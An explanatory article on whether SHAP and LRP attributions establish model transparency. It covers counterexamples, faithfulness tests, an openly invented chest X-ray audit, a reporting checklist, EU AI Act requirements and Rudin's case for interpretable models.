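| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
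| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the sample (1, 1), the output is 1, and changing $x_2$ has no effect as long as $x_1$ stays at 1. In this analysis, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not.

If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with $x_1$ known, 1.25 with $x_2$ known and 1 with both known. The exact SHAP values are then

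$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1.25) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.25 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25$$

$x_1$, the feature that determines the output, gets zero attribution, and all of it goes to the irrelevant feature, $x_2$. These values contain no sampling error. A single baseline of (0, 0) also ranks $x_2$ first, with values of 0.5 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, but a baseline of (0, 1) gives −0.5 and 0, which ranks $x_1$ first by absolute value.

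Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, measured how often SHAP ranks an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. This reversal occurred for at least one of the 16 possible inputs in 61.7% of the functions, but in only 10% of all function-input pairs. An irrelevant feature had the largest score in 0.16% of pairs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such reversals exist for any number of yes-or-no features, but the proof doesn't show how common they are in trained networks.

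One reply is that SHAP measures something different. If $x_1$ is unknown, learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, so $x_2$ does carry information about the output. This justifies the calculation, but not reading the score as the reason for this prediction. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that changing the definition of an explanation from a minimal set to the smallest possible set would make no difference, because most of its examples have only one explanation. It adds that SHAP values also fail to match adversarial examples, which are changes to the input that alter the prediction. In the table above, any such change must include a change to $x_1$.

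Others have defended SHAP by pointing to its wide use and its contributions to published discoveries. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour. They also answer the objection that their examples are artificial yes-or-no functions by describing a continuous model with two real-valued features. The first feature determines the model's output, yet SHAP gives that feature 0 and the second 0.5.

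The later papers no longer blame Shapley values themselves. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problem entirely to $v(S)$, the function that gives the value of each set of known features. The proposed replacement sets $v(S)$ to 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the example, this gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes the idea as crediting the features that make a set sufficient for the prediction, much as older work on voting credits the members who can swing a decision.

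Checking every possible input is impractical for complex models, so the replacement method, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of them. Létoffé and colleagues compared its top-ranked features with SHAP's, using an overlap score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.84 for a decision tree on a small flower dataset and close to 0 for a convolutional network on digit images. But a digit image has 784 pixels and the score depends mostly on the top five, so two noisy runs of SHAP might also overlap very little. The study needed repeat runs to show how much of the gap comes from the change in definition rather than from noise.

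LRP doesn't reliably fix the problem. These two networks both reproduce the table of four outputs:

$$f_A = -0.5 + 1.5x_1 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad f_B = 1 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) - 1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1)$$

At (1, 1), LRP-0 gives (1.5, 0) for the first network, which identifies the relevant feature. For the second network it gives (0, 0), because both hidden neurons are off and the bias receives the whole score. The four-row table immediately shows which feature determines the prediction, but comparing either LRP-0 result with SHAP's (0, 0.25) would not.

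### Same explanation, same prediction

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose a test that does use many samples. If an explanation gives the reason for a prediction, other samples with the same explanation should get the same prediction. Write $e(x)$ for the explanation of sample $x$, and $x'$ for another sample drawn from the data. Their two measures are

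$$\text{consistency}(x) = P\bigl(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\bigr)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(x) = P\bigl(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x) \text{ applies to } x'\bigr)$$

Suppose a method gives 50 scans the explanation "bright patch in the upper left", and the network labels 45 of them diseased and 5 healthy. Consistency is 0.9 for each of the 45 and 0.1 for each of the 5, so the average is 0.82. Suppose also that 200 scans have such a patch, whether or not the method gives it as their explanation, and the network labels 120 of them diseased. The explanation's sufficiency for a diseased scan is then only 0.6, so the patch alone doesn't account for the prediction.

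Consistency depends on how coarse the explanation is. If two samples have the same SHAP values and baseline, completeness makes their scores equal, so a two-class model with one score gets a consistency of 1 regardless of what it has learned. In practice, no two heatmaps are identical, so there are no samples with matching explanations to compare. Consistency becomes useful when the researcher reduces each heatmap to something that can recur, such as its two highest-ranked regions. Sufficiency also needs a rule for when an explanation applies to another sample. A heatmap doesn't provide that rule, because it shows where the network responded but not what it responded to.

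Researchers can test whether agreement between SHAP and LRP is informative by computing consistency twice, first for samples with the same top region under SHAP, and then for only those samples where that region also ranks first under LRP. If consistency is 0.82 in the first case and 0.83 in the second, LRP's agreement adds almost no information about the prediction.

All of these tests assume that nobody has tampered with the model, because developers can also build models that yield misleading explanations.

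### Five claims in order of strength

A paper that reports similar SHAP and LRP maps could be making any of five claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The maps overlap in the figures shown | The figures, with the settings of both methods | Every other sample |
| SHAP and LRP agree on this dataset | Random samples, mismatched pairs and repeat runs, with errors reported separately | Whether the agreement depends on training |
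| The maps reflect what this network computes | Maps that change with the learned weights and the class, and removal tests that beat random order with more than one replacement value | Which property of a marked region matters |
| The network relies on a named feature | A change to that feature that alters the output more than a similar change elsewhere | Which other features it relies on |
| The model is transparent | A structure that people can read and use to predict the output | Whether the model is right |

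The first three rows build on each other, but the fourth doesn't need them, because a researcher can erase a hospital tag and rerun the network without computing a heatmap. Heatmaps mainly help the researcher choose which feature to edit.

Attributions alone can't establish the fifth claim. The three one-feature models above have the same output and the same SHAP value at $x = 2$. At $x = 2.1$, they return 1.05, 1 and 0.9, and the SHAP value at $x = 2$ doesn't help a user predict which of these outputs a given model will return. Anyone who can read the formulas can calculate all three. More heatmaps would rule out some models, but each map covers only one sample, so the user would still have to guess how the model behaves between those samples.

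Salih and colleagues define transparency as the opposite of a black box, with the potential to be understandable by itself. They also write that explanation methods should narrow the gap between accuracy and transparency by converting black boxes into a more understandable form. But SHAP and LRP don't change the model they explain. A study can still use forward simulation to test whether people can predict the model's behaviour on new data, a weaker claim that Salih and colleagues call simulatability. Agreement between two explanation methods can't replace that experiment.

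### An audit of an invented study

The following study and its numbers are invented. A convolutional ReLU network detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.94. The paper's first figure shows four correctly classified X-rays. Their Deep SHAP and epsilon-LRP maps are red over the collapsed lung. The paper concludes that the two methods "confirm the model's transparency". An auditor receives the network and the test data and runs the checks below.

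| Check | Invented result | Supported conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The four X-rays in the figure | Maps overlap in all four | The maps overlap in these four |
| 100 random correct predictions | Average SHAP–LRP correlation 0.62; mismatched pairs 0.41 | Agreement exceeds the control |
| 100 random errors | Average correlation 0.48; mismatched pairs 0.41 | Agreement is barely above the control |
| The correct predictions again, with random weights | Average correlation 0.37 | Part of the agreement depends on training |
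| Score drop after removing equal numbers of patches | Marked by both 1.9; SHAP only 1.7; LRP only 0.6; neither 0.5 | SHAP finds patches that matter, with little help from LRP |
| Erasing the chest drain from 120 X-rays that show one | 66 predictions change; 5 change when a similar strip elsewhere is erased | The network relies on the drain |
| Pasting a drain into 120 X-rays of healthy lungs | 42 predictions change; 6 change with a similar wire | The network treats a drain as evidence of a collapsed lung |

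Two Deep SHAP runs with different background images correlate at 0.81, so even perfectly matched SHAP and LRP maps would correlate at only about 0.90, which is 0.49 above the control. The actual correlation is 0.21 above the control on correct predictions and 0.07 above it on errors. If the correlation varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 100 errors is uncertain by about 0.06, so the true excess on errors could be close to zero.

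A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. It appears in X-rays of patients who already have a diagnosis, so a network that relies on it is least useful for the patients who need one. SHAP and LRP both marked the drain in 31 of the 100 correct predictions, so they agreed on a feature that the network does use. The paper's figure doesn't show this, because none of its four X-rays has a drain. Among patients without a drain, the network's AUROC is 0.81.

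Editing the X-rays to erase the drain might itself change the network's predictions. This is unlikely to explain the result, because erasing a control strip of the same size elsewhere changed only 4% of predictions, against 55% for the drain. The lower AUROC for patients without a drain, measured on unedited images, also supports the conclusion that the network relies on the drain.

The auditor would replace the paper's conclusion with something like this:

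We have not shown that the network is transparent. On 100 randomly chosen correct predictions, SHAP and LRP maps of the same patient agreed more closely than maps of different patients (average correlation 0.62 against 0.41), but on errors they agreed hardly more closely. Erasing a visible chest drain changed 55% of predictions, so the network relies partly on signs of treatment. Its AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.81 for patients without a drain.

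### A ten-item reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for any study that uses attributions, though they don't present it as an agreed standard. Items 1 to 3 specify the question, items 4 to 7 the method, and items 8 to 10 the evidence. The right-hand column shows the checklist filled in for the invented study after the audit.

| Item | What to report | Invented study |
|---|---|---|
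| 1 | The model, its training data and the output being explained | ReLU network for X-rays; score for "collapsed lung" before the softmax |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and how the map is displayed | Pixels added up in patches; signed values, no clipping |
| 3 | The baseline or reference data | 100 training images for SHAP; zero for LRP |
| 4 | What it means for a feature to be absent, or how inputs are perturbed | SHAP compares the X-ray with background images; LRP removes nothing |
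| 5 | The path, combinations of features or sampling design | One backward pass per background image for SHAP; one for LRP |
| 6 | Which mathematical properties hold and which don't | Deep SHAP only approximates Shapley values; biases absorb some LRP relevance |
| 7 | Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty | Repeat correlation of 0.81 for SHAP; LRP has no randomness |
| 8 | Results of weight or label randomisation | Agreement measured, but not how much each method's own maps changed |
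| 9 | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Removal test done; stability under small input changes not measured |
| 10 | Known faults that may apply | Shared algebra of Deep SHAP and LRP; edited X-rays may look unnatural |

The completed table shows gaps in the audit at items 8 and 9. The gap at item 9 is easy to miss. One of Sarpong and Commey's two examples of a completed checklist, for a credit-risk model, reports infidelity under that item but no measure of stability.

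A comparison of SHAP with LRP should also report three details that the checklist doesn't specify. None of the ten items mentions LRP's propagation rule by name, although the survey treats the rule as one of the choices that define an attribution. The checklist also doesn't cover how the researchers picked their samples or what level of agreement they would expect by chance.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

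In law, a system can count as transparent without having a readable structure. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make the systems' operation transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article doesn't prescribe SHAP, LRP or any other method. For the invented network, a warning that it performs worse on patients without a chest drain would help those organisations interpret and use the output appropriately more than two similar heatmaps would.

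Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with some exceptions. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A heatmap explains at most the system's output. In a lending decision, for example, it doesn't show how much weight the loan officer gave that output or what else the officer considered.

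In 2026, the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July and moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

### Interpretable models or attributions for debugging

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions shouldn't depend on black-box models that are explained afterwards. She points out that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original model. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user can't easily tell where.

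This argument applies best to explanations that imitate the whole model. An exact SHAP value doesn't imitate the model, and it can be correct as a measure of something narrower. But calling a model transparent on the basis of its SHAP values treats them as a substitute for a readable model, and the argument does count against that.

Rudin also disputes the belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. She writes that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tables of meaningful features, once the data are properly prepared. For example, she cites a short list of rules that predicts rearrest from age, sex and number of previous offences about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. She also shows two saliency maps of the same dog, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost alike, but someone who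 saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing.

Her case is harder to apply to raw images and sound. A linear model with a weight for each of 10,000 pixels has a simple formula, but nobody could use it to follow a diagnosis. Interpretable image models usually need extra structure, such as comparisons with typical image parts, and researchers have to check that people understand those parts correctly. Still, a team can try a readable model first and measure how much accuracy it would lose. In the invented study, the team might classify X-rays by the size of the gap between the lung and the chest wall. If this simpler model did as well as the network on patients without drains, the team would have little reason to explain the network.

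Attributions have a more modest use in debugging, where a map only has to suggest a fault that someone can test. Following a false lead wastes one experiment, but the test may also reveal a real fault, like the image padding that Lapuschkin and colleagues found. For text models, Sarpong and Commey describe a version of the planted-shortcut test, in which researchers insert known words into the training texts and check whether the attribution method ranks those words near the top. Other researchers use attributions during training, penalising the model when it relies on features that experts have marked as irrelevant.

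The response to disagreement is also different in debugging. When SHAP marks the drain and LRP doesn't, someone debugging the network has a reason to erase the drain and run the network again, whereas someone trying to show that the network is transparent has to explain why the two methods disagree.
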